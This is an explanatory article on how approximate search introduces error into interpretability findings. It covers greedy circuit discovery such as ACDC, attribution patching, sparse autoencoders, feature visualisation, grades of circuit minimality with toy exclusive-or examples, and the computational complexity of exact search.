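# Approximate search as a source of error in interpretability findings

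## How interpretability findings depend on a search

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic arranged in layers, and training adjusts the numbers in the chain until the outputs are good. Nobody designs the resulting method, so researchers try to reconstruct it by studying the value each unit (neuron) takes on a given input, called its activation, and the connections that carry these activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions.

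In practice, the splitting and the describing are often searches. A researcher defines a large set of possible answers, scores some of them, and reports the best one found. The finding depends on three choices: the space of candidates, which is the full set of possible answers; the objective, which is the rule for scoring each candidate; and the procedure, which is the method for finding a candidate with a high score. The procedure usually examines only a tiny part of the space. The space and the objective express what the researcher wants to know, while the procedure is a compromise made because computing time is limited. Even so, a different procedure can produce a different finding.

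### Four families of search

A circuit is a subset of a network's components or connections that researchers propose as responsible for a behaviour. One much-studied behaviour is completing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The candidates are all the subsets. The main score is faithfulness: how closely the circuit, with the rest of the network disabled, reproduces the full network's output. Smaller circuits also count as better. Disabling works by patching, which means replacing a component's activation with a zero, an average or a value from another input. For the war sentence, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, describe taking the replacement values from the same sentence with 1901 as the starting year, which keeps the grammar and removes the constraint. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues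 (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, write faithfulness as a ratio:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly the output favours the right answer over the answer that a contrasting input would call for, C is the circuit, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with everything patched. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the network on this measure, and 0 means that it recovers nothing. Researchers usually look for a circuit either with a greedy search, which deletes connections one after another without revisiting earlier choices, or by ranking connections by attribution score, a fast gradient-based estimate of what patching each one would do. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, a greedy search of this kind.

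Researchers use sparse dictionaries because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, where each direction is a fixed pattern across many neurons. The candidate is the whole dictionary, along with the encoder that computes which directions are present in an activation and how strongly. The score is better when the reconstruction is accurate and uses few directions. The procedure is gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts all of them slightly to improve the score.

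Feature visualisation searches for an input, usually an image, that strongly activates a chosen part of a network. Every possible image is a candidate, and its score is the activation of the chosen neuron or group of neurons. The article *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the standard method, which starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the activation, adjusts the image to increase it, and repeats.

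A neuron description is a statement of what a neuron detects. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025), the candidate descriptions are logical formulas over a list of labelled concepts, such as "(Cat OR Car) AND White". Each formula is scored by intersection over union, which is the number of image positions where the neuron is active and the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. If the neuron is active at three positions and the formula is true at four, with two in common, the score is 2/5. The usual search method is beam search, which builds formulas one concept at a time and keeps only a fixed number of the best partial formulas at each step.

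### Why exhaustive search fails

A circuit either includes a given connection or leaves it out, so a network with n connections has 2^n subgraphs. GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model by current standards, has about 32,000 connections at the level of detail that Conmy and colleagues used, and 2^32,000 has more than 9,600 digits. For the task of completing a range of years, ACDC kept 68 of those connections. Even if the right circuit were known to contain exactly 68, there would be about 10^210 sets to try, and testing each would require running the network over a set of inputs. Testing every connection individually still takes on the order of n runs, which Mueller and colleagues found too slow for the larger models in their benchmark.

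There may be no fast way to find the best circuit without checking all the others. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many circuit-finding problems on multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of network, are NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every instance of such a problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The paper also rules out several standard kinds of guaranteed approximation for many of the hard problems. The proofs concern the worst case, and the problems may be easier on the networks that training produces.

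Images and dictionaries vary continuously, so a search cannot check every candidate. Formulas over a fixed list of concepts form a finite set, but La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that a full search in one standard setting would take 2.8 × 10^14 operations. That is too many for brute force but few enough for pruning to help, and their algorithm is guaranteed to find the best formula within the restricted space it covers.

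### Four reasons an answer can fall short

Suppose a visitor to a large city wants a restaurant for a quiet dinner, chooses by average star rating, and looks only at places near the station. The best of these has 4.6 stars, but the visitor never sees one across the river with 4.9. The 0.3-star shortfall is search error, which arises when a procedure returns a candidate that scores worse on the procedure's own objective than the best candidate does.

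Objective error is the shortfall that remains when a search finds the best candidate under the objective, but the objective does not measure what the researcher wants to know. For example, suppose a visitor looking for a quiet restaurant checks every listing and books the one with the highest rating, 4.9 stars. The food is superb, but the room is deafening. The search was perfect, so the error comes from the rating, which did not measure quiet.

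The 4.9 may also rest on seven reviews and would settle at 4.3 after several hundred. This is estimation error, which comes from scoring candidates on a finite sample of inputs instead of all the inputs of interest. If four restaurants share the top rating, the visitor has to pick one on some other ground, perhaps the order of the list. A friend who runs the same search may pick a different one without either of them having made a mistake. This is non-uniqueness, in which several candidates score equally well and the objective gives no basis for choosing between them.

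Search error has a simple measure. If J(c) is the score of candidate c, then

optimality gap = J(best) − J(found)

where "best" is the highest-scoring candidate in the space and "found" is the one the procedure returned. For the visitor near the station the gap is 0.3 stars. (Where a low score is good, as with the size of a circuit, the two terms change places.) The difficulty is that J(best) is usually unknown. Anyone who turns up a better candidate has shown that the gap is at least as wide as the improvement. To show that the gap is narrow is much harder, because it takes a proof that nothing in the space scores above some bound.

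Learning theory has long divided error in a similar way. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet split the error of a trained predictor into approximation error (the available functions do not include the ideal one), estimation error (the training sample is finite) and optimisation error (the algorithm stopped short of the minimum). Their optimisation error corresponds to search error. They have no term for objective error because they measure success by the expected loss, whereas interpretability researchers can seldom measure success by the objective they optimise. The SAE objective, for example, rewards sparsity in the hope that sparse decompositions are easier to understand, and Sharkey and colleagues point to evidence that this connection fails when the optimisation is strong enough.

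Search error and objective error can also hide each other, as they have in machine translation. Translation systems assign a probability to every possible output sentence and use beam search to look for the most probable one. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built an exact search and ran it on a standard English–German test set. Beam search had missed the most probable output for most sentences, even when it kept 100 candidates at each step. But for more than half of the sentences, the most probable output was an empty translation, and the systems had worked because beam search missed it. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports an experiment in which translation quality peaked when beam search kept 10 candidates, then fell with larger beams as the outputs became too short. So a smaller optimality gap does not guarantee a better answer,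 and a researcher who improves the search may uncover a fault in the objective.

### Which claims need a good search

Some claims, such as "this circuit reproduces the behaviour", concern only the candidate that the search returned. To check this claim, a researcher patches everything outside the circuit, runs the network, and compares the outputs. The check is the same whether the circuit came from an algorithm or a guess. Shi and colleagues distinguish among three criteria that earlier work had used to judge circuits. Faithfulness is measured on a given circuit, whereas minimality (the circuit contains nothing superfluous) and completeness (it leaves out nothing that matters) "involve searching the space of circuits".

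Even a direct check of a circuit depends on how it is done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the patching methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same, and that small, reasonable-looking changes of method often gave the same circuit a significantly different score. A researcher can therefore check only that the circuit reproduces the behaviour under a stated kind of patching and on stated inputs. Those inputs should be ones the search did not use, because a search favours candidates that happen to do well on its own sample.

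"No smaller circuit exists" is a claim about every other candidate in the space. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a toy network of six components. Its inputs x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, and it combines the components' outputs by exclusive-or, under which two equal values cancel. Component v1 outputs x2. Components v2 and v3 both output x1, v4 and v5 both output the exclusive-or of x1 and x2, and v6 always outputs 0. After the cancelling, the network's output is simply x2. The four grades run from weak to strong:

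- A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one component whose removal breaks it. The whole network already qualifies, since it fails without v1.
- A locally minimal circuit breaks whichever single component one removes. The set v1 to v5 passes this test.
- A subset-minimal circuit breaks whichever group of components one removes. The pair v2 and v4 passes, because their outputs combine to x2 and neither suffices alone.
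- A cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest faithful circuit of all, and here that is v1 by itself.

A greedy search that starts from the full network and deletes one component at a time can remove only v6, so it stops at five components even though one is enough. Only the last grade supports the claim that no smaller circuit exists. Refuting that claim is far easier because it takes only one counterexample. For example, Shi and colleagues removed 20% of the connections from two published circuits with little effect on how well the circuits approximated the model.

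Researchers often conclude that a component plays no part because it is absent from a circuit. In the toy network, the pair v2 and v4 is a perfectly faithful circuit that omits v1, yet v1 can do the entire job alone. A better search would have found v1, but better search does not always resolve the question. Among the faithful circuits that omit v1, four pairs tie for smallest (v2 or v3, joined with v4 or v5), and each leaves out two components that another pair uses. Before inferring from a component's absence that it is idle, a researcher has to know that no equally good circuit contains it.

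A claim that two models work differently is usually based on comparing the output of one search with the output of another, so the difference may come from the searches rather than the models. Conmy and colleagues report a case where changing the order in which ACDC visited connections affected the result for the same network. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, reran circuit discovery on 100 resampled versions of each dataset and also varied the settings. They obtained very different circuits from the same model. A difference between two models is therefore weak evidence that they work differently unless it is larger than the difference between two runs on one of them.

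The claim that a neuron has no simple description typically rests on the low score of the best formula found. The score could be low because no good formula exists, or because beam search discarded the beginning of one, since a concept that scores badly alone may be part of a good longer formula. A high-scoring formula keeps its score however poor the search was, but a negative claim depends on both the search and the space of formulas searched. Even the exact algorithm of La Rosa and Gilpin covers only formulas up to a set length that add one distinct concept at a time from a fixed list. If a neuron detects something missing from that list, it will seem to have no simple description however thorough the search is.

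## Four views on how much search error matters

Researchers disagree about how much search error matters. Most were building a method rather than arguing this point, and their views show in the reasons they give for building it. These views fall roughly into four groups.

### Findings need guarantees

A circuit doesn't show how good the search that found it was, because a circuit of 40 components looks the same whether the smallest faithful circuit has 39 components or 4. Hadad and colleagues therefore consider it a serious weakness that most circuit-discovery methods are heuristics without proofs. They warn that even a locally minimal circuit, which would stop being faithful if any single component were removed, may give a "misleading sense of minimality". They also see a safety concern, because people hope to rely on circuits when judging whether a network is safe, and a circuit that matches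 the network on sampled inputs may stop matching after a tiny change to those inputs. So they want proofs that a circuit matches the network over whole regions of inputs, which address estimation error, as well as proofs about its size, which address search error.

Hadad and colleagues argue that researchers can bound a circuit's optimality gap, even though nobody can check the astronomical number of possible circuits. Suppose a researcher finds three groups of components, with no member in common, and shows that every faithful circuit must include at least one member of each group. Every faithful circuit then has at least three components. If a search has already found a faithful circuit of five, its optimality gap is at most two, meaning it has at most two more components than the smallest faithful circuit. They concede that the software for such proofs cannot yet handle state-of-the-art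 models.

La Rosa and Gilpin make the corresponding case for neuron descriptions. Beam search "cannot backtrack on earlier decisions", so its formulas may offer "a partial and potentially misleading view of neuron behavior". La Rosa and Gilpin also argue that finding the true optimum is useful even if beam search does well. If beam search consistently finds the best formula, this may reveal something unknown about the labelled images. Researchers designing a faster method also need a known optimum to measure it against.

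When no formula fits a neuron well, they write, optimality is "not of interest", so they suggest running beam search first and then looking for the optimal formula only for neurons that look interpretable. This saves a great deal of time, but the filter could exclude a neuron whose good formula beam search missed.

### A cheap search is enough if a real test follows

The developers of attribution patching accept from the start that their search is approximate. Let M be the measure of the output, a a component's activation on one input, and a′ its activation on a contrasting input. Patching measures the true effect, M(a′) − M(a), one component at a time. Attribution patching replaces it with

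estimate = (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

where ∇M(a), the gradient, is the rate at which M changes as each number in a changes slightly. The formula treats M as a straight line between a and a′. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, supply the estimate for every component at once.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, presents the method as an "exploratory, hypothesis-generating technique, not a confirmatory technique". The researcher runs activation patching on the components with the highest estimates, so no finding has to rest on the estimates. Nanda cares far more about false negatives than false positives, because an unimportant component with a high estimate wastes only one check, while an important component with a low estimate never gets checked. Nanda defends the method on the grounds that it "mostly breaks in the contexts where activation patching also breaks",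 so the researcher loses little by starting with it.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trace the false negatives to two causes. One involves attention heads, the parts of a language model that fetch information from earlier words. Each head divides a fixed total of attention among those words. When nearly all of it rests on one word, a slight change to the head's inputs barely shifts the attention, so the gradient is close to zero. Swapping in a completely different value might still redirect it.

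The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the straight-line estimate puts that decrease at 9.9, the estimated total is only 0.1, and the component drops far down the ranking.

Kramár and colleagues fix the attention problem by recomputing the attention step exactly and approximating only what follows. To address cancellation, they repeat the estimate with one layer's gradient blocked at a time, which separates the opposing routes. After patching the top-ranked components, they patch random groups of the rest to look for missed effects. If no group changes the output much, a large missed effect is unlikely. This test gives a statistical bound on the size of any remaining false negative, which partly provides the guarantees Hadad and colleagues want but is not a proof. Kramár and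 colleagues advise choosing how much to check based on the use. Someone who can tolerate false negatives may skip the random groups, and someone who can also tolerate false positives may sometimes skip patching altogether.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) gave the strongest encouragement for fast search in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. They found that attribution scores matched true patching effects only loosely, but ranking connections by these scores recovered previously published circuits better overall than ACDC, which Conmy had helped develop. They call this surprising, though a ranking can still be useful despite large errors in individual scores if the important connections stay near the top.

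Even so, they recommend running ACDC afterwards on whatever the faster search keeps. They also acknowledge that their metric is imperfect, because people made mistakes when finding the published circuits by hand, and that such metrics "do not precisely capture meaningful human understanding".

A later paper tries to identify in advance which estimates need checking. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of the straight-line estimate as

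true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here δ is a′ − a, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how M curves. Their reliability score is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the estimate. The straight line is usually a fair approximation when the score is well below 1, but when the score is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate and may even reverse its sign. They propose to screen every component with little compute, flag those with a high score, and add the curvature term only for these. In their analysis, most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, so correcting only for the patched component's own nonlinearity cannot remove it.

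Even with better estimates, this view is limited because the effects of components can interact. The estimates, and the patching that checks them, usually concern one component at a time, whereas a circuit test disables everything outside the circuit at once. Zhang and Wang note that the number of calculations needed to measure all the pairwise interactions grows with the square of the number of components. A test of the finished circuit includes these interactions, but only for that circuit.

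### The objective is the weaker link

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) conclude in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that a better optimiser helps only as far as the objective measures the right thing. Many circuit searches give every connection an attribution score, then greedily assemble a connected set with a high total. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the greedy step with integer linear programming, which finds the best-scoring set exactly, but the higher totals "did not translate to significantly higher faithfulness scores". They infer that the attribution scores differ from the true importance of the connections, and think exact selection may still show its full benefit with better scores.

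Whether this counts as objective error depends on the objective. If the aim is the highest total score, exact selection leaves no search error, and the error comes from the scores. If the aim is faithfulness, the whole two-stage method is a heuristic, because it never measures faithfulness while choosing connections. The search has then missed any circuit of the same size that is more faithful. A supporter of guarantees could therefore cite the same result as evidence that researchers should use faithfulness itself as the search objective.

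One view, from work on images, is that stronger optimisation can do harm. Christopher Olah and colleagues explain in *Feature Visualization* that simply optimising an image to excite a neuron produces "a kind of neural network optical illusion", full of fine noise that never occurs in real life. The search meets its objective, because the neuron responds strongly, but that objective leaves out what the researcher wanted to learn, which is what the neuron detects in ordinary pictures.

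Their remedy is to add a preference for natural images to the objective. A researcher can penalise fine noise, require the image to keep exciting the neuron after small shifts and rotations, or search only among images that a model trained on real pictures can generate. A stronger preference gives more realistic images, but it can also replace one objective error with another, because it may be unclear which parts of the image reflect the neuron and which reflect the preference.

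Olah and colleagues still think the search matters. The *Feature Visualization* abstract describes visualisations as "often limited by optimization problems that can be solved with standard techniques". One such technique rescales the image space so that the search moves more evenly through coarse and fine patterns. Rescaling leaves the optima unchanged but may lead the search to a different local optimum, so changing the procedure can bring some of the improvement that a better objective would.

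### Several answers may be equally good

On this view, runs often disagree because more than one explanation passes the usual tests, not because one of the runs went wrong. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrow the term "identifiable" from statistics, where it describes a model whose parameters are uniquely determined by the data. In networks small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations, they find that the usual tests do not single one out. The explanations that pass are incompatible, since they propose different algorithms for the same behaviour or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

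Méloux and colleagues leave open how much this matters. On a pragmatic view, uniqueness "is not essential if the explanations meet functional goals" such as predicting or controlling the network. Anyone who wants to know what the network really computes needs stricter tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify causally whatever it leaves out. They don't think preferring the simplest explanation is enough, because one extra node seems a poor reason to reject an entirely different account. They also doubt that uniqueness is always attainable, and cite the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

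Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) take a more reassuring view in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They compared circuits that a search had extracted for the same task from common and from rare words. The circuits had different connections, but the tests gave no reliable sign that they computed different things. They propose that discovery algorithms "sample from an equivalence class of valid subgraphs", meaning a set of interchangeable circuits. A network often has several routes for the same information, and a greedy search for a small circuit has to drop some of them, so a slight change in the inputs can change which ones it keeps. A difference in structure is therefore not enough to show a difference in mechanism, and they recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select.

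That advice works for rivals that share one mechanism. It would make little sense for the rivals Méloux and colleagues describe, because a majority vote between two incompatible algorithms may produce a circuit that implements neither.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, extend the argument to dictionaries. They trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights, and the SAEs learned different sets of features (the directions in the dictionary). They conclude that a dictionary is "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of the features the model truly uses. There are many useful ways to divide the space into categories, and each category can be divided further.

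They attribute the variation to the many local optima of the SAE objective, which fits less neatly with the idea that nothing has gone wrong. If these optima score equally well, the variation is non-uniqueness. But if some score better, the runs that ended in the worse ones contain search error, even if their features are useful.

### Where the views are compatible

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of claim as one. Nanda's quick search and real test suit claims about a single circuit, and the bounds that Hadad and colleagues seek suit claims about all the others. The two methods can also be combined, using a quick search to find a candidate circuit and a bound to show how much smaller, at most, the best one could be.

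Exact search is useful even to researchers who blame the objective, because it rules out search error as the cause of a disappointing result. Nikankin and colleagues could blame the scores because their exact method had ruled out a poor selection of connections. Enumeration is similarly useful to those who argue that several answers can be equally good. Méloux and colleagues had to search for every perfect answer to show that more than one exists. Even an answer guaranteed to be minimal may tie with others for the smallest size.

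Non-uniqueness also limits what testing can establish. If many circuits pass the same intervention, a pass supports the circuit the researcher found but does not count against the others. Asking for stricter tests also means asking for a better objective, so the position of Méloux and colleagues is close to the view that the objective is a bigger problem than the search.

### Where they part

What remains is mostly a disagreement about facts, and the answers may differ from one kind of search to another. Four questions divide the views:

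- **How large are the gaps?** If ordinary searches usually come close to the optimum, proofs cost a great deal and change little. If the gaps are wide, testing only the candidates that a cheap search returns leaves much undiscovered.
- **Do conclusions change when the gaps close?** A better search might remove a few redundant connections and leave the explanation intact. It might also replace a concept in a neuron's description, so that the neuron seems to detect something else.
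- **Is the optimum the right answer?** La Rosa and Gilpin treat the best formula as the ground truth that other methods approximate. Olah and colleagues found that the image which excites a neuron most can be a poor guide to what it detects.
- **Do near-equal answers support the same account of the model?** If they do, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for their circuits, a researcher can report any one of them or their common core. If they support incompatible accounts, even a perfect search under the same objective cannot decide between them.

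## How greedy circuit search misses smaller circuits, and what exact search costs

In a search for the smallest faithful circuit, the optimality gap is the number of extra components or connections that the search kept. Small examples show how a greedy search ends up keeping too many of them, and exact methods can bound the gap in very small networks.

ACDC is the natural search to examine because researchers still use it and many later methods share its structure. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose it in 2026 because, on models with more than 160 million parameters, its circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size found using attribution scores kept 2–15%.

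### How ACDC decides what to drop

The researcher supplies a graph of the network's connections, a set of inputs that show the behaviour, a matching set of contrasting inputs, and a threshold τ. In one task from Conmy and colleagues, the inputs are sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "John". The contrasting sentences mention three different people, so they do not call for either name. ACDC then works as follows:

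1. Start with the whole network as the circuit.
2. Begin at the output and move back towards the input, one component at a time.
3. At each component, take the incoming connections in a fixed order. Patch one of them with the value it carries on the contrasting input, and run the network.
4. If the output gets little worse, leave that connection patched for good. Otherwise, restore it.
5. After the last connection, return whatever remains.

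"Little worse" has an exact meaning. Let G be the full network, H the current circuit, and H′ the same circuit without the connection under test. ACDC drops the connection if

D(G, H′) − D(G, H) < τ

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 when the circuit gives every possible next word the same probability as the full network does, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart.

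On a coarse graph of GPT-2 Small, a run on the John-and-Mary task took 8 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the connections sometimes took several hours.

ACDC compares each circuit with the one just before it, not with the full network, so many small losses can add up. Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC on a four-layer model that fills in variable names in Python documentation. With τ = 0.095, the final circuit had a divergence of 1.2, almost 13 times the threshold. With τ = 0.005, the divergence was 0.33, or 66 times the threshold. A low threshold does not guarantee a faithful circuit, so the researcher has to measure the finished circuit separately.

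### Why threshold and order change the result

The Python model has 1,377 connections. ACDC kept 258 of them at the lower threshold and 34 at the higher one, and one attention head appears only in the larger circuit. On average, the 34-connection circuit scored the wrong variable names higher than the right ones, as did a 37-connection circuit that earlier researchers had proposed by hand. Each threshold sets a different trade-off between size and accuracy, so the two runs had different objectives, and the difference between 258 and 34 is not in itself search error.

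Some omissions come from the choice of score rather than the search. GPT-2 Small has "negative" heads, which lower the probability of the right name. If circuits are scored by how strongly they favour that name, removing a negative head improves the score, so even a perfect search would discard it. ACDC never found the negative heads with that score, and with the divergence as its score it found them only at very small thresholds. At τ = 0.00398, it kept 443 of 32,923 connections, and the resulting circuit included negative heads but also several heads that the original hand analysis had not reported.

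The order in which ACDC visits components can change the circuit it finds, even when the search problem is the same. ACDC normally visits later layers before earlier ones and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, Conmy and colleagues got better results by visiting the heads in increasing order. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) also reports that the choice among reverse, random and numerical order significantly affects how well ACDC identifies circuits.

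The order of testing matters because the effect of removing one component depends on which others remain. Suppose component a only switches off component b, which would otherwise corrupt the output. A search that tests a first keeps it, because removing it would let b corrupt the output. The search then tests b and drops it, because b has no effect while a switches it off. This makes a unnecessary too, but the search does not test it again. A search that tests b first drops both. ACDC works backward from the output, so it tests b before a, because b comes later in the network. That order avoids the error in this example but does not prevent every error of this kind.

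One remedy is to try several pruning orders. *LAWFUL* (2026) describes a search that builds a circuit by repeatedly adding the most helpful component, then prunes it in eight random orders and keeps the smallest result. *LAWFUL* claims only that no single further component can be removed, relative to the circuit from the previous threshold, not that the circuit is minimal overall.

### Why backup components go missing

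Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer to show a further limitation. Two attention heads each output 1, and a later layer combines their outputs x and y as

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. This is an OR gate: the result is 1 if at least one head outputs 1. When ACDC patches the first head with 0, the result is 1 − ReLU(0) = 1. Nothing has changed, so ACDC drops that head. When it patches the second head as well, the result is 1 − ReLU(1) = 0, so ACDC keeps it. The final circuit contains whichever head ACDC visited last.

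Trained models have similar backups. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that found heads in GPT-2 Small that stay largely inactive until the main heads for the John-and-Mary task are disabled, and then take over. While the main heads are in place, patching a backup changes little, so ACDC is likely to drop it.

If the aim is to find the smallest faithful circuit, returning only one head of the toy OR gate is not a search error. One head is enough, and an exact search would also return one. That aim is wrong for a researcher who wants to find every part that can produce the behaviour.

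Patching in the opposite direction reveals both heads. If both start patched to 0, restoring either one brings the result back to 1. This direction fails on an AND gate, where restoring one input alone has no effect, but ordinary deletion detects both inputs there. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) therefore combines ACDC's deletions with a second strategy, aiming to recover complete gates.

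### A network where every greedy deletion order fails

The toy network that Hadad and colleagues use to illustrate minimality is a clear case of search error. Writing exclusive-or as ⊕, its six components are

v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2, v6 = 0

and their exclusive-or is x2, because equal terms cancel.

Removing a component sets it to 0, and a circuit is faithful if it outputs x2 for all four combinations of inputs.

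The circuit {v1, v2, v3} computes x2 ⊕ x1 ⊕ x1 = x2, so it is faithful. Without v1 it outputs x1 ⊕ x1 = 0, and without v2 or v3 it outputs x1 ⊕ x2. All three components therefore look essential, since removing any one of them breaks the circuit. But v2 and v3 only cancel each other, so v1 alone is also faithful. A search that removes one component at a time cannot find this smaller circuit, because removing either v2 or v3 first makes the output wrong.

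The network is small enough to check every circuit. Of the 64 possible subsets, 16 are faithful, and half of those include the idle v6. The other eight are:

| Faithful circuits without v6 | Size | Every single removal breaks it | Every group removal breaks it | Smallest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {v1} | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {v2, v4}, {v2, v5}, {v3, v4}, {v3, v5} | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
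| {v1, v2, v3}, {v1, v4, v5} | 3 | Yes | No | No |
| {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} | 5 | Yes | No | No |

The last three columns correspond to local, subset and cardinal minimality, and all 16 faithful circuits meet the weakest grade, quasi-minimality. All eight circuits in the table are locally minimal, although the largest is five times the size of the smallest. (Hadad and colleagues describe the five-component circuit as only quasi-minimal, but removing v2 from it leaves x1 ⊕ x2, and the other single removals break it too.)

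Greedy deletion from the whole network stops at five components whatever the order of deletion, so restarting with a new order would not help. A search that starts with no components and adds the most helpful one at each step would choose v1 first. The optimality gap of four components comes from the direction of the search and the size of its steps.

The same trap exists without exclusive-or. In a proof, Hadad and colleagues use a network whose output on inputs between 0 and 1 is

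ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x = x

with a separate component for each of the three terms. Removing any one of them changes the output, but the first two can go together. Adding more such cancelling pairs makes the excess as large as one likes: with m pairs, greedy deletion keeps 2m + 1 of these components where one would do. There is therefore no general limit on how far a greedy circuit can be from the smallest.

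Tests that combine several criteria can have the same weakness. In *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics*, Niels and Iván show that a circuit can meet the formal definitions of faithfulness, completeness and minimality from the original study of the John-and-Mary task and still contain a smaller circuit that also meets all three. Some incomplete circuits even become complete when components are removed.

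These constructions prove that large gaps are possible, but not that they are common in trained networks. Greedy search can also recover a circuit exactly. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, and with zeros as the patch values, it recovered both circuits perfectly at every threshold. Compiled networks probably have little of the redundancy and cancellation that training can produce, so this is a favourable case.

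### What each greedy method guarantees

Hadad and colleagues match methods to grades of minimality. In the table, n is the number of components, and a check is one test of whether a circuit is faithful.

| Method | Checks | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | About log₂ n | Returns a quasi-minimal circuit |
| One pass of single deletions | n | Passes through a quasi-minimal circuit on the way |
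| Repeated passes until nothing more can go | Up to n(n + 1)/2 | Returns a locally minimal circuit |
| One pass, when adding components never breaks a faithful circuit | n | Returns a subset-minimal circuit |

For a graph with 32,000 connections, these formulas give about 15 checks for binary search, 32,000 for one pass, and up to 512 million for repeated passes. These counts are for a fixed test that any circuit either passes or fails. ACDC's test depends on the previous step, so the guarantees apply to ACDC only approximately.

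The binary search method from Adolfi and colleagues lists the components in some order and removes a block from the front of the list. If the remaining circuit is still faithful, it tries a longer block; if not, it tries a shorter one. It stops when removing the next component in the list would make the circuit unfaithful. That component can't be removed from the remaining circuit, but many of the others left in the circuit may be unnecessary.

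A search method with a weak guarantee can still return a good answer, because a guarantee sets only a minimum standard and does not determine which method will do best on a particular network. On the exclusive-or network, with the components listed from v6 down to v1, binary search first removes v6, v5 and v4 together, and the remaining three components are faithful. It then tries removing v3, which fails, so it returns {v1, v2, v3} after two checks. Repeated single deletions need 11 checks and return five components. If the list starts at v1, however, binary search returns the whole network.

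### How monotonicity helps

A test is monotonic if adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. The exclusive-or test is not monotonic, because {v1} passes but {v1, v2} fails.

If the test is monotonic, one greedy pass always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit C contained a smaller circuit C′ that also passed the test, and let c be a component that is in C but not in C′. When the search tried removing c, the current circuit still contained all of C, so the circuit without c still contained C′. Because the test is monotonic, the circuit without c would have passed, and the search would have dropped c. But c is in the final circuit, so C′ cannot exist.

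Even when the test is monotonic, greedy search can miss the smallest circuit. Suppose a circuit passes such a test if it contains component *a* or all of *b1* to *b100*. If the search tries removing *a* first, it can drop it because the hundred others are still present, but it must then keep all hundred. If it tries *a* last, it ends with only *a*. Both results are subset-minimal, but one is a hundred times the size of the other.

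Hadad and colleagues show how to construct a monotonic test, meaning that a circuit that passes will still pass after components are added. The circuit's output has to match the network's, within a tolerance, for every input in a small region. It also has to match when the components outside the circuit are set to any values that inputs in the same or a larger region could produce. Adding a component to the circuit restricts that component to its true value, which was already one of the allowed values, so the larger circuit is tested only on cases that the smaller one already passed.

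The proof also requires that if two components can each take a certain value, they can take those values together. This is a strong assumption, because all the activations in a real network come from the same input, and some combinations may never occur.

### How hard the exact problem is

Complexity theory is the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) applied it to explanations based on input features, comparing multilayer perceptrons with simpler models. Adolfi and colleagues later extended the approach to circuits inside the network. Most of their problems have a local version, in which the circuit has to match the network on one given input, and a global version, in which it has to match on every possible input.

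| Question | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a faithful circuit of at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is there one of at most u neurons that is also subset-minimal? | NP-complete | In Σ₂ᵖ and NP-hard |
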